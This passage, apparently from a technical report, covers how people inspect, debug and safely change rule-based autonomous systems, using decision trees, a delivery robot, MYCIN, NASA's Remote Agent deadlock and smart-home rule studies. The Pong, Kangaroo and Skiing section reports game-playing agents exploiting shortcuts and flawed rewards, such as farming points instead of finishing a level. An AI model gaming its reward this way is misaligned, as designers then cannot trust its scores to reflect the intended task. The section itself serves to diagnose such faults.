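The participants in the apartment experiments were online workers who earned between $1.00 and $2.50, had a short training session and lost nothing by being wrong. A trained operator should already know the rules and so have more attention left for the situation. Experience also helps people recognise an odd reading or a strange obstacle.

In real work, though, an operator may supervise several machines and see thousands of routine decisions before a bad one. The participants met the odd apartments within a few minutes and had to give a price for each, whereas an operator can do nothing and let the machine continue.

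The task also differed, because a person can move a price part of the way towards a better one, but an operator usually has to accept an action or override it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that results might differ with decision trees, rule lists, domain experts or other fields. An auditor can't use their findings to estimate what share of mistakes a drone operator would catch, but they are good reason to reject the argument that operators will catch mistakes because they can read the rules. A supplier who makes that claim should test it with trained operators, the actual rules and some deliberately wrong actions.

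### Conditions on a path that make no difference

A reader can trace a tree without error and still misunderstand what caused the action. Suppose an engineer gives the delivery robot a bumper switch, so that it stops if an obstacle is near or something touches the bumper:

```
obstacle within 2 m?
   yes: stop
   no:  bumper pressed?
           yes: stop
           no:  battery under 15%?
                   yes: go to the charger
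                   no:  follow the route
```

If the robot touches a glass door that its distance sensor missed, the path through the decision tree is "no obstacle within 2 m, bumper pressed, stop". The pressed bumper alone is enough, because the robot would also have stopped if the sensor had detected the door. But the path lists both conditions, so a reader could think both were necessary. Any tree for "A or B" that tests A first has this problem. If a tree tests ten separate reasons to stop, one after another, the path to the last one lists ten conditions, nine of which are irrelevant.

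To check whether a condition is necessary, the reader can drop it from the path and follow both answers to its question, keeping the other conditions fixed. If every end point reached gives the same action, the condition is unnecessary. Dropping "no obstacle within 2 m" leads only to end points where the robot stops, so that condition can be removed. Dropping "bumper pressed" also leads to end points that send the robot to the charger or the route, so that condition has to stay.

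Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, proved that a path can contain any number of conditions beyond those needed to guarantee its result, even in some trees that are as small as possible. They found unnecessary conditions in textbook examples and in trees from many learning programs, including programs that find provably optimal trees. They warn that an irrelevant condition in a medical tree could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. A computer can remove such conditions in negligible time, so an engineer could add a shortened path to every entry in a trace.

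Even a shortened path may not give the only reason for an action. If an obstacle is near and the bumper is also pressed, the path contains only "obstacle within 2 m, stop". A reader might predict that the robot will drive off when the obstacle moves away, but the pressed bumper will keep it stopped.

### What a computer can explain quickly

A computer can run a tree, a weighted formula or a neural network on any one input almost instantly. Answering questions about many inputs at once can take much longer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation such questions take for different types of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. In the table, "quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method is quick for every model of that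 type unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

| Question | Decision tree | Weighted formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs alone guarantee the output? | quick | quick | hard |
| How few inputs would have to change to alter the output? | quick | quick | hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output? | hard | quick | hard |
| With some inputs fixed, how many situations give "yes"? | quick | hard | hard |

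Trees and weighted formulas both do better than networks, but neither is better than the other on every question. For a tree, a computer can quickly remove unnecessary conditions, but finding the smallest set that guarantees the result is hard. Removing conditions in a different order can leave a set of a different size, and the computer may not try the order that leaves the smallest. For a weighted formula, a computer can find the smallest set by ranking the inputs by how strongly they push the total towards the result, then adding the strongest until the rest cannot reverse it. So a formula that people struggle to work out in their heads may be easy for a computer to explain.

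Some products combine the votes of several trees or formulas, which can make explanation harder again even when each one is readable. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that computers can explain a small group of trees efficiently, but that explaining even a small, fixed number of weighted formulas is hard. All these results describe the worst case as models grow. They don't measure how well people read models, and a computer can often explain a small model by checking every possibility.

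### Too many situations to check one by one

A system with 20 yes-or-no inputs can face 2^20, or 1,048,576, different situations. A reader who spent ten seconds on each would need 364 eight-hour days. A computer can run a short set of rules on all of them in seconds, but somebody still has to state what the right action would be.

People manage this many situations by reading them in groups. A path that tests three of the 20 inputs covers every combination of the other 17, which is 131,072 situations. A tree with eight such paths describes the whole policy in eight lines. The number of paths therefore matters more to a reader than the number of situations. A tree that tested every input on every path would have 1,048,576 end points and would be no easier to read than a complete list of the situations.

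A small tree can also show what a system will never do. Silva and colleagues trained simulated drones to follow wildfires that always spread from the southeast to the northwest. The resulting tree never sent the drones south or east. A reader could learn this from the tree's end points, without tracing any inputs, and predict that the drones would not follow a fire that turned south.

Such shortcuts work less well as the number of rules grows. Twenty rules form 190 pairs that might conflict, and 100 rules form 4,950. In a first-match list, the last of 100 rules applies only if the 99 conditions above it are all false. Each yes-or-no fact that the system remembers doubles the number of combinations a reader may have to consider.

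The number of cases to consider also grows over time, even when the rules are short. The original delivery robot has only four situations to tell apart, but ten readings in a row can form 4^10 sequences, which is again 1,048,576. Many of these could never happen on a real pavement, but a reader can't tell which ones from the three rules.

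## Tracing an unexpected action to its cause

Even careful readers will fail to predict some of a system's actions. After an unexpected action, an investigator has to explain only the situation in which it happened, not every situation the system might face, and a good trace records that situation. The investigator then works backwards from the action to the rule that produced it, and from the rule to whatever should have been different.

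### A stalled delivery robot

Suppose a customer rings to say that a parcel due at 13:58 has not arrived. The operator's map shows the delivery robot standing still, and a shopkeeper confirms that the pavement in front of it is empty.

The investigator first writes down what the robot did, what it should have done, and why. Here it stopped at 13:50 and stayed put, and it should have driven on because nothing was in its way. Sometimes the expectation is wrong. An operator who thinks the robot can steer round obstacles will report a fault whenever it waits behind a parked van, even though it has no rule for doing so.

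Next, the investigator recovers the inputs and the internal state at the moment of the decision. These have to come from the trace, because conditions may have changed by the time anybody looks. It is wise to copy the trace and any stored state before restarting the robot, since a restart may erase them. The relevant entries are:

| Time | Nearest obstacle | Battery | Rule that applied | Action |
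|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:49 | 7.5 m | 63% | 3 | follow the route |
| 13:50 | 1.4 m | 63% | 1 | stop |
| 14:10 | 1.4 m | 61% | 1 | stop |

According to the trace, the obstacle rule applied. Working through the list of rules by hand with 1.4 m and 63% gives the same answer. If the two answers differed, the investigator would have to find out whether the robot was running the reviewed rules.

To learn which input mattered, the investigator changes one input at a time and runs the rules again. The robot still stops with the battery at 100% or 5%, but it follows its route with the obstacle at 2.1 m, so the stop depended on the distance reading. This method can fail when an action has two sufficient causes, such as a near obstacle and a pressed bumper. The robot would still stop if only one of them changed, so the investigator should also change inputs in pairs.

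The investigator then has to decide where the fault lies. A robot that stands still for twenty minutes could have at least four different faults:

| Where the fault lies | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|
| A rule | The obstacle was 14 m away, and somebody had typed 20 m into the rule instead of 2 m |
| An input | The trace gives an obstacle at 1.4 m, but the pavement was empty |
| An interaction | Two robots met, and each stopped for the other |
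| A missing rule | A van blocked the pavement, and the robot had no rule for calling the operator |

The shopkeeper's report suggests a faulty input, and the operator finds a wet leaf over the distance sensor. False readings can do much more harm. In 2008, they helped cause Qantas flight 72 to pitch down twice in mid-flight.

These categories overlap. The leaf caused a false input, but the robot also lacks a rule for a reading that stays at 1.4 m for twenty minutes. The investigator should report both problems because they need different repairs. The operator can wipe the sensor today, and an engineer can write the missing rule for next time.

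The last step is to reproduce the fault. The robot should stop when the leaf is put back and move again when it is removed. Feeding the installed program a reading of 1.4 m on a test bench is a weaker check, because it confirms only what the obstacle rule does, and that was not in doubt.

### A Pong player that followed the wrong object

The best evidence that reading rules can uncover a hidden fault comes from Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues trained game-playing agents called SCoBots, whose decision logic people can read.

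A SCoBot receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then compute relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. A small neural network learns by trial and reward which action to take, and the researchers distil it into a decision tree with VIPER. The tree then plays the game itself, so anyone who reads it can see the rules that determine each action.

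The Pong trees scored 17.2 on average, on a scale from −21 to 21, against 14.6 for a human player. The scores gave no sign of a fault, but when Delfosse and colleagues followed a path through a tree, they found that the tree compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles and made little use of the ball.

The researchers could explain this absurd-looking strategy once they studied the opponent, whose paddle follows the ball up and down with a small delay. They had a player make random moves for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle at every tenth frame. The correlation was 99.6%, where 100% would mean that the two heights always rose and fell in exact proportion. So an agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is nearly always lined up with the ball too. The researchers suggest that the paddle may even have been the more reliable guide,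 because the ball flickers on the screen.

The researchers then tested this explanation by making the opponent invisible while leaving it in play. An agent that tracked the ball should have played almost as well as before, but the trees' scores fell to the level of random play. So did the scores of ordinary deep agents, which are neural networks that play from the screen image. By reading the tree, the researchers had also found a weakness in these networks, which nobody could have inspected in the same way.

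People had tried to inspect the deep agents with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's choice. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a competent player, but did not show how the agent used each object. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that only altering the game can expose such a shortcut in an agent of this kind.

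Removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the problem. The new trees scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against an invisible opponent. This shows that Pong can be played without seeing the other paddle, so the difficulty of the game does not explain the earlier failure. The ordinary score was a poor test for this flaw, because the earlier trees had scored 17.2, and the difference is well within the variation between runs.

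In another game, Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who should climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The trees showed that the agent punched monkeys. It averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, but did not complete the level. The rules were a good way to earn the reward, so the mistake was in the reward rather than the rules. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the retrained agents achieved a level-completion score of 100%.

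A repair can cause another unexpected action. In Skiing, the researchers rewarded an agent according to its distance from the two flags it was supposed to pass between, and it learned to stop between them. The researchers then had to add a reward for speed.

Shortcuts like the one in Pong seem to be common. Blüml and colleagues took agents trained on 17 games and tested them on about 30 altered versions, most of them no harder for people than the originals. In one version of Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road on which all the cars have stopped. Every type of agent did worse overall, although SCoBots dropped the least, by 20%. People in an online study of 128 players adapted far better after only 10 to 15 minutes of practice. Such a drop shows that an agent relied on something it should not have, but the investigator still needs readable rules, or many more altered games, to find out what.

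The Pong case is weaker evidence about inspectors in general, because the people who read the tree had built the system. They did not ask outsiders to look for the fault, and they did not measure how many faults they missed themselves. They also got near-perfect object positions from the game's memory, whereas a robot has to work them out from a camera. In a further test with simulated errors, agents that missed 5% of objects and saw the rest slightly out of place still learned about as well in every game but Kangaroo. But those agents were networks, so the test doesn't show whether a tree trained on poor data would be as easy to read.

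The designers' list of objects also limits what a reader can find. Delfosse and colleagues note that their lists cannot represent the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, so no tree built on them could show how an agent uses its walls.

### The Remote Agent deadlock

In Pong, a single path through the tree was enough to make the researchers suspicious. In larger programs, a fault may come from the timing of two parts that both look correct.

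In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control the spacecraft Deep Space 1. Remote Agent made its own plans, carried them out and diagnosed faults on board. According to *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, it took over at 11:04 on a Monday morning and had met 70% of the experiment's objectives by 7:00 the next day. Then it failed to carry out an expected command, which according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999) was to shut down the ion engine. The Executive, the part that issues commands, had stalled, but the rest of the program and the spacecraft were working normally. The team gathered as much information as it could from the Executive, ended the run, and found the cause by late afternoon.

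The team had tested the program at length. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that realistic simulators were scarce and ran no faster than real time, so the team managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of them. The team ran most tests on simpler machines and found between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. The fault that stopped the Executive did not appear in more than 300 hours of system-level testing. SpaceDaily quoted a team member, Muscettola, as saying that the program had run about 3,000 times on Earth.

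Simplified, the faulty code was a loop in one of two tasks that ran at the same time:

```
repeat:
   if event 1 has not happened since the last check:
       wait for event 1
   update the count of event 1
   signal event 2
```

Call this task A. Task B waits for event 2 and then signals event 1. The check is there so that A does not wait for an event that has already happened, and it nearly always works. But the computer switches between the tasks, and it can do so between A's check and A's wait:

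| Step | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks for event 1, which has not happened | |
| 2 | | signals event 1, then waits for event 2 |
| 3 | begins to wait for event 1 | still waiting |

A signal wakes only a task that is already waiting, so task A misses it. A will not signal event 2 until event 1 happens again, and B will not signal event 1 until it gets event 2, so both wait forever in a deadlock. Preventing the computer from switching tasks between the check and the wait fixes this. A person who reads the loop from top to bottom will find nothing wrong with it, because the fault occurs only when another task acts partway through.

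Havelund and colleagues were in a separate NASA group that wanted to know whether its methods could have found the error. On the Friday after the failure, the Remote Agent team sent them the Executive's source code without saying where the error was. They knew only that it involved an exchange between a planning process and an Executive process. Some of the group read the code that afternoon and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, though they were not sure the error was among them. On Saturday they passed these lines to colleagues, explaining how the code was organised but not what they suspected. By Sunday morning the colleagues had built a simplified model, and a model checker found in it the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

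The investigation needed both methods. The readers cut the program down to a size the model checker could handle, but they had only a suspicion. The model checker then produced an exact order of events that led to the deadlock. Thousands of ordinary test runs had failed to reproduce the deadlock because testers do not control when the computer switches tasks, whereas a model checker tries every order.

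The readers also had relevant experience. In 1997, the same group had modelled another part of the Executive, reducing about 3,000 lines of code to 500, and had found five errors. One involved the same gap between a check and a wait. Members of both teams recognised the pattern in 1999, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that this helped greatly to narrow the search. Readers who had never seen the pattern might well have missed it. The episode is good evidence for inspection by experts who know a system's past faults, but weaker evidence of what a careful newcomer would find.

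The discovery in 1997 did not prevent the failure in 1999, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the earlier study ended. That study was meant to evaluate model checking, and nobody was assigned to apply the technique to the whole program. An organisation that finds a fault in one rule should search for the same pattern elsewhere, including in code it writes later.

The Remote Agent team also wrote a repair, but mission managers decided not to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, reported that analysis had shown it was safe to continue without the repair. On Friday, Remote Agent ran for another six hours with the fault still in place and met the remaining objectives.

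### Which rule applied, and why the rule exists

Even a complete trace may omit what an investigator needs to judge a rule. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, could explain its steps by referring to its rules. When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to learn which rule needed the answer. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people would be more likely to accept such a program if it could explain its actions.

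Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives an example. MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN shows a rule that uses the answer to work out whether the patient's immune system is suppressed. After another WHY, it shows that this will help to establish whether the patient has received steroids. A further WHY brings up this rule:

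```
IF    the infection is meningitis
and   only circumstantial evidence is available
and   the infection is bacterial
and   the patient is receiving corticosteroids
THEN  the cause may be E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2)
      or Pseudomonas (0.1)
```

The numbers are weights of evidence. The doctor can now see that MYCIN treats steroids as a sign of these bacteria, but not why. Steroids weaken the immune system, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. MYCIN could not give this reason because nobody had put it in the rules. Wallis and Shortliffe mention a similar gap in a MYCIN rule for giving two antibiotics together, which does not say that the drugs reinforce each other.

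In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls joining the project in 1975 and being puzzled by one of its simplest rules, which was against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. Clancey knew what the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this can break the rule when an infection threatens a child's life, because stained teeth are the lesser harm. A person who has only the trace can confirm that the rule applied but cannot judge whether it should have.

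An investigator has the same difficulty when deciding whether a rule is at fault. Suppose the delivery robot runs out of battery on its way to the charger, and the trace shows that it set off at 14%, as its battery rule requires. The engineer may have set the threshold at 15% because the trip from the farthest customer used 9%, which left a safe margin. If the company has since added customers farther away, the rule is now wrong even though nobody has edited it. The program's three lines don't record how the engineer chose the threshold, so the investigator can't discover this by reading them.

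The order of conditions and rules can be just as hard to interpret. One MYCIN rule applies to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. A reader might take the age limit for medical evidence, but Clancey explains that it was there to stop MYCIN asking whether a child was an alcoholic, so it had to come before the condition about alcoholism. The order of the rules, however, often did not reflect anybody's judgement, because MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them. Somebody who wondered why it asked about alcohol before steroids could have searched for a medical reason that did not exist.

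These gaps made the program hard to maintain. Clancey (1982) reported in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written MYCIN's rules found them difficult to modify. Reorganising the rules for a successor, NEOMYCIN, took many hours of consultation with the original authors. An investigator who suspects a rule should therefore talk to the person who wrote it, if that person can still be reached.

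A written reason for each rule would help, but somebody has to decide how much it should explain. Clancey points out that fully explaining the tetracycline rule would soon require the theory of chemical bonds. Most readers are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand, such as not wanting black teeth, so operators and engineers may need different notes.

Clancey later doubted that such notes could prove a rule correct, since people can find arguments for or against almost any rule as circumstances change. On this view, it is more useful to record what went wrong when people used the previous version. For the delivery robot, an engineer might write, "Raised from 10% to 15% in March, after two robots ran flat on the hill." An investigator can check that against the traces from March, and anyone who wants to lower the threshold again will know to test the lower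 value on the hill first.

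## Changing a rule and checking the change

Once an investigator has traced a fault to a rule, an engineer has to change that rule to fix the fault without breaking anything else. Being able to read the rules is not enough for this. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) watched people go from seeing a system misbehave to submitting a repair, and found that most attempts failed without help.

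### Five faults in a simulated house

The researchers recruited 30 people online and gave them a simulated house whose lights, blinds and doors ran on rules. Each rule had a triggering event, optional conditions and an action, such as "IF the sensor detects motion, WHILE the time is after 7 pm, THEN turn on the light". For each task, participants learned what the rules should achieve and what was going wrong. They acted out a daily routine in the house to experience the fault, then tried to correct the rules.

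| Fault | Ideal repair |
|---|---|
| The light turns on even when it is bright | add a condition |
| The blind opens when it is dark outside | add a condition |
| The light turns on too late in winter | change the time |
| The garage door is sometimes left open | add a rule |
| The entrance gate is sometimes left open all night | add a rule |

Ten people edited the rules by hand, and the other twenty chose from repairs that one of two programs suggested. Each person did five tasks, for a total of 150 sessions and 84 hours. Two researchers graded each result from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (completely correct).

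Five of the ten people who worked by hand fully repaired the winter light, which needed only an earlier time in an existing rule. No other task had more than two full repairs, and most attempts at the blind, garage door and gate tasks scored zero.

### Misunderstandings behind the failed repairs

In 21 of the 50 unaided sessions, participants misunderstood the logic of a single rule, and none of those sessions ended in a full repair. Many people confused events with states, even though a tutorial had explained the difference. Some wanted a rule to run at 10 pm as well as at its usual times, so they added the condition "WHILE the clock is 10 pm". The rule then ran only if its triggering event happened at exactly 10 pm, which it almost never did.

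In seven sessions, people misjudged how rules combine. One rule opened the bedroom blind whenever the brightness fell below level 1, to let in more sunlight, but it also opened the blind when someone turned off the lamp to go to sleep. Some participants added a rule to close the blind at 10 pm, expecting it to cancel the first rule for the rest of the night. But the new rule closes the blind only once, so if the lamp goes off at 11 pm, the first rule opens it again.

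The old rule needs an extra condition, such as that it is light outside. Four of the ten participants missed this fix because they did not know the house had an outdoor light sensor. Another plausible condition, "WHILE the time is before 10 pm", works for someone who goes to bed at eleven but fails at half past midnight, when the time is again "before 10 pm".

The scoring guide also describes a repair that is worse than the fault. The garage rule closed the door after two minutes unless an infrared sensor detected something in the doorway. If somebody was standing there when the two minutes ended, the door stayed open. Deleting the sensor condition makes the door close, but it may close on a person, and the guide says this solves the problem "in a really dangerous way". The tutorial had shown participants how to stop a garage door from closing on people, so this edit would bring back a fault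 they had just seen repaired. The safe repair is to add a rule that closes the door when the sensor stops detecting something.

### What suggested repairs changed

One of the two programs asked people to mark on a timeline when a device had acted wrongly or failed to act. The other inferred these moments from what people did by hand, such as closing a blind within a minute of its opening. Both then searched for edits that would have corrected at least 30% of these cases in the recorded history. They ranked the edits by a score:

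```
score =  missing actions now performed
       + wrong actions now prevented
       - other actions lost
       - 0.25 x other actions added
```

The penalty for added actions is small because people often forgot to mark some of the times they had wanted the device to act. A small penalty makes sense for a lamp, but an unwanted action by a robot or a door lock may do more harm than a missed one, so an engineer should choose different weights for those devices.

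People who marked the faults themselves did significantly better than the unaided group on the bright light, the garage door and the gate. People whose program inferred the faults did significantly better only on the light. That program never suggested a correct repair for the gate, because the occupants were asleep while the gate was open and did nothing the program could learn from. For the window blind, both programs found the right repair, but only 50–60% of participants chose it.

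Zhang and colleagues write that after misunderstanding a rule's logic, people now succeeded in 14 of 23 sessions with the first program and 12 of 20 with the second. Their appendix, however, gives these figures for sessions in which people misread a rule's wording:

| Sessions in the appendix | By hand | Faults marked | Faults inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood a rule's logic | 21 | 13 | 8 |
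| of which fully repaired | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Misread a rule's wording | 3 | 23 | 20 |
| of which fully repaired | 0 | 14 | 12 |

The appendix is probably right, since its counts for the separate tasks add up to these totals. If so, the suggestions were much less helpful to people who misunderstood the logic than the main text reports, with 5 full repairs in 21 sessions instead of 26 in 43.

The table also shows a drawback of suggested repairs. People misread rules far more often when they had not written them, for example by taking "office" for "outside" or "above" for "below". In 10 of the 100 assisted sessions, they rejected every correct repair offered. One person turned down the right repair for the blind because she thought an extra condition would make the rule run more often. The programs could preview what each repair would have done in the past. The interviewers had explained the preview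 beforehand, but people used it in only 9 sessions. An organisation that wants reviewers to look at such a preview should make it a required step.

Language models can now suggest repairs too. In *SmartHomeSecure* (2026), three open models correctly repaired 87, 91 and 93 of 100 smart-home rule files that contained deliberate errors. A person may still have to decide whether to accept a suggestion, and many of the assisted participants made that decision wrongly.

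### Would trained staff do better?

Among the people who worked by hand, those with programming experience scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was only 0.275 (p = 0.053). Experience could also mislead them. Seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up on the garage door because they wanted a loop that would keep checking the sensor, and the rule language has no such loop.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, also found that people differed in how much they gained from readable rules. Fifty people played a cooking game with a computer teammate. For most of them, a decision tree with only two or three leaves controlled the teammate, and one group could edit the tree between rounds. In one of two kitchens, this group scored higher than people who could only look at the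 tree. Looking at the tree without editing it brought no measurable benefit in either kitchen. In the kitchen where editing helped, people familiar with decision trees improved more from round to round. The editors did not significantly outscore people whose teammate was an unreadable neural network in that kitchen, and they did worse than those people in the other.

Unlike the people in the simulated house, a trained engineer should know the rule language and the sensors, and can spend days on a repair instead of five minutes. But the participants had only a few rules to read and had already been told what was going wrong. With just ten people in each group, the study is not a sound basis for predicting how often a professional would fail. Its list of errors is more useful because a reviewer can check for each one: mistaking an event for a state, expecting a new rule to cancel an old one,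 or forgetting a sensor.

### Keeping the edit small

Take the extra line that stops the delivery robot from leaving its charger too early:

```
1. obstacle within 2 m                    ->  stop
2. battery under 15%                      ->  go to the charger
3. at the charger and battery under 90%   ->  stay
4. otherwise                              ->  follow the route
```

Before testing the line, the engineer should write down which decisions it is meant to change. Here, it is meant to change only the decisions of a robot that has begun to charge. A change in any other decision is a side effect.

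An edit should have small effects, but their size has little to do with how much text the edit changes. For example, deleting the sensor condition from the garage rule changes very little text but has a terrible effect. It also helps to make one change at a time, so that the engineer knows which one to undo if something goes wrong.

Some repairs require more than a small change. Delfosse and colleagues fixed their Pong agent by hiding the opponent from it and retraining it. Retraining produces a new tree, so an inspector has to read the whole tree again.

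### Replaying old traces

The engineer can then run the old and new rules on the inputs in past traces and list every decision that differs. At 10:31 in the robot's trace, the old rules sent it off with its battery at 15%, whereas the new ones would keep it at the charger, as intended. But the trace records only the obstacle distance and the battery level, so the engineer first has to find out from other records when the robot was at the charger. This problem can arise with any edit that uses a new input.

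A month of traces should also show the line's known side effect, if a robot passed the charger at 60% on its way to a customer during that month. The engineer can avoid this side effect by using the two states DELIVERING and CHARGING instead.

The engineer should keep this case as a regression test, a stored situation with its correct action that engineers rerun after every edit. Each fault an investigator traces should become one too. Otherwise, the next engineer may remove a condition without knowing which accident it was meant to prevent.

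Replay becomes unreliable after the first decision on which the old and new rules differ. If the robot had stayed at the charger at 10:31, it would not have met the obstacles recorded at 10:40. The engineer can still compare the two sets of rules on each recorded input, but needs a simulator to see how the rest of the day would have gone.

### Simplifying a tree and testing its performance

Engineers sometimes change a tree only to make it easier to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitate neural networks, and cut branches from them. After each cut, they run the tree on its task again and measure its average reward. They keep the cut only if the tree passes what they call a non-inferiority test, meaning its reward has not fallen by more than an agreed margin. They record each accepted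 cut with its measured effect, so an auditor can see how they reached the final tree.

In their most elaborate method, the lowest acceptable reward for cut number i is

```
floor(i) = min( max( R(i-1) - D, P ), G )
```

R(i−1) is the average reward before the cut, D is the most reward a single cut may lose, and P is the lowest reward acceptable at any stage. G is the original tree's reward minus D, which stops an unusually good result from raising the required minimum too far. Suppose the original tree earns 200, D is 10 and P is 160. The first cut must leave a reward of at least 190. If it leaves 192, the next cut must leave at least 182. Later cuts can lower the reward further, but never below 160, so the total loss can never exceed 40.

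The results for a simulated moon landing show why one average may not be enough:

| Leaves | Average reward | Spread (±) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |

With such a wide spread, a tree could pass by luck if the engineer ran it only a few times. A stricter test would require the average minus its margin of error to be above the floor.

The method also cuts the least-visited branches first, which is risky for safety rules. If the delivery robot rarely meets an obstacle, its obstacle rule will be among the first candidates for removal. Ringer and Tokic recognise that some rarely used branches are crucial, and rely on the reward test to save them. But that works only if the test runs contain enough obstacles and the reward penalises collisions heavily. It is safer to mark certain rules as unremovable.

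They also did not test whether people understood the smaller trees better. They used the number of leaves as a stand-in for readability, and they say user studies are still needed.

### Checking the whole rule set

A new rule can look harmless and still cause trouble in combination with others. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, asked 15 students without programming experience to enter 12 rules. A program called EUDebug compared each new rule with the existing ones and warned of loops, contradictions and duplicates. Three of the rules worked as follows:

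```
you leave work      ->  lock the office door
door locks          ->  arm the camera
camera is armed     ->  unlock the office door
```

Together, these rules unlock the office whenever its owner goes home. After the warning, all 15 students discarded the last rule, but four of them considered only that rule in their explanation and missed the chain. The students had more trouble with a loop that would copy a photo between three services forever. Three kept it, and three of those who discarded it did not understand what was wrong. Every student received the warnings, so the study can't show how many would have noticed the problems without them.

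EUDebug checks only for its three kinds of problem, whereas a model checker can test any requirement an engineer can state formally. Suppose the engineer rewrites the delivery robot's rules with two states but includes the obstacle rule only in DELIVERING. Given the requirement "never drive with an obstacle within 2 m", a model checker would return a counterexample in which the battery runs low, the robot switches to CHARGING, a pram appears, and the robot drives on. Old traces would reveal this fault only if a robot had met an obstacle on its way to the charger.

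The engineer should recheck every requirement after an edit, even those that seem unrelated to it. For agent programs, Fisher and colleagues run the check on the program itself, so nobody has to build and update a separate model. Wherever a sensor report might arrive, the checker explores what happens with and without it.

In one example, a robot searches for earthquake survivors. Researchers proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave an area, it also believes that it has found someone or that the area is empty. This holds even if the sensors miss a person under the rubble. To prove that the area really is empty when the robot has found nobody, the researchers had to assume that the sensors always detect a survivor. If a company later fits cheaper sensors, that stronger guarantee may no longer hold, even though nobody has edited a rule.

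People also need to check that the formal requirement means what they intended. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating such requirements back into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can compare them with what they asked for.

A requirement can become weaker when it is translated into a property that a model checker can verify. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) wrote a one-rule agent program to keep a nuclear-inspection robot from hitting things. The robot had to stop immediately if it detected an obstacle within 5 cm. Their model checker could not express time limits, so they proved only that if the agent believes the robot is too close, the agent will eventually believe that the robot has stopped. A robot that took ten minutes to stop would satisfy this property. They acknowledge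 the limitation, and they tested the real robot in a laboratory, where it stopped every time.

A separate proof covers a rewritten version of the program that passes the stop command to the robot. The real program is described as letting the robot move again when the stop signals cease, but the rewritten version keeps it still until a message cancels the stop. The proof therefore can't confirm that the real program restarts the robot at the right time.

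Engineers can avoid this kind of mismatch by running the same model they checked. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) describes a tool that converts a behaviour tree into a formal model, which engineers can check and then run on the robot. *BehaVerify* (2026) presents another verification tool for behaviour trees.

Some systems have too many states for a complete search. For robots, *AS2FM* (2025) uses statistical model checking, which simulates runs until there is enough evidence about whether a requirement holds. If 299 independent runs produce no violation, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs would violate the requirement. A failure rate just under 1% may be acceptable for late parcels but not for collisions. The result also applies only to the conditions in the simulator.

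### Review by people and by software

Engineers at JPL combined human review with automatic checks when they wrote the software for the Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012. Reviewers are good at finding design flaws but less reliable at spotting routine coding errors, and a review session becomes less effective beyond a few hundred lines of code. So JPL also ran four analysis programs on all the code every night, and the problems they found overlapped surprisingly little.

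Reviewers added their comments to the same list as the programs' reports. The engineer responsible for each part of the software had to answer every item with "agree", "disagree" or "discuss", and a single meeting settled any remaining disputes. Between 2008 and 2012, JPL held 145 of these reviews, covering about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from software. About 84% of the items led to a change in the code, at almost the same rate for both sources.

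The engineers disagreed with 12.3% of the items, but a third of those objections were overruled at the final meetings and a fix was required. That is a good reason not to let the author of a rule make the final decision about it. The figures don't show how many faults the reviewers and programs missed.

JPL also used model checking on critical parts of the software. Engineers reran the check on the rover's file system after every code change, and it often caught mistakes they had just made.

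For a short rule list, a second engineer can read every line and the list of changed decisions in an afternoon. The review works best if this engineer predicts the effects of the edit before seeing the test results, because a reviewer who already knows the tests passed may read the rule less critically.

### Releasing the change and going back

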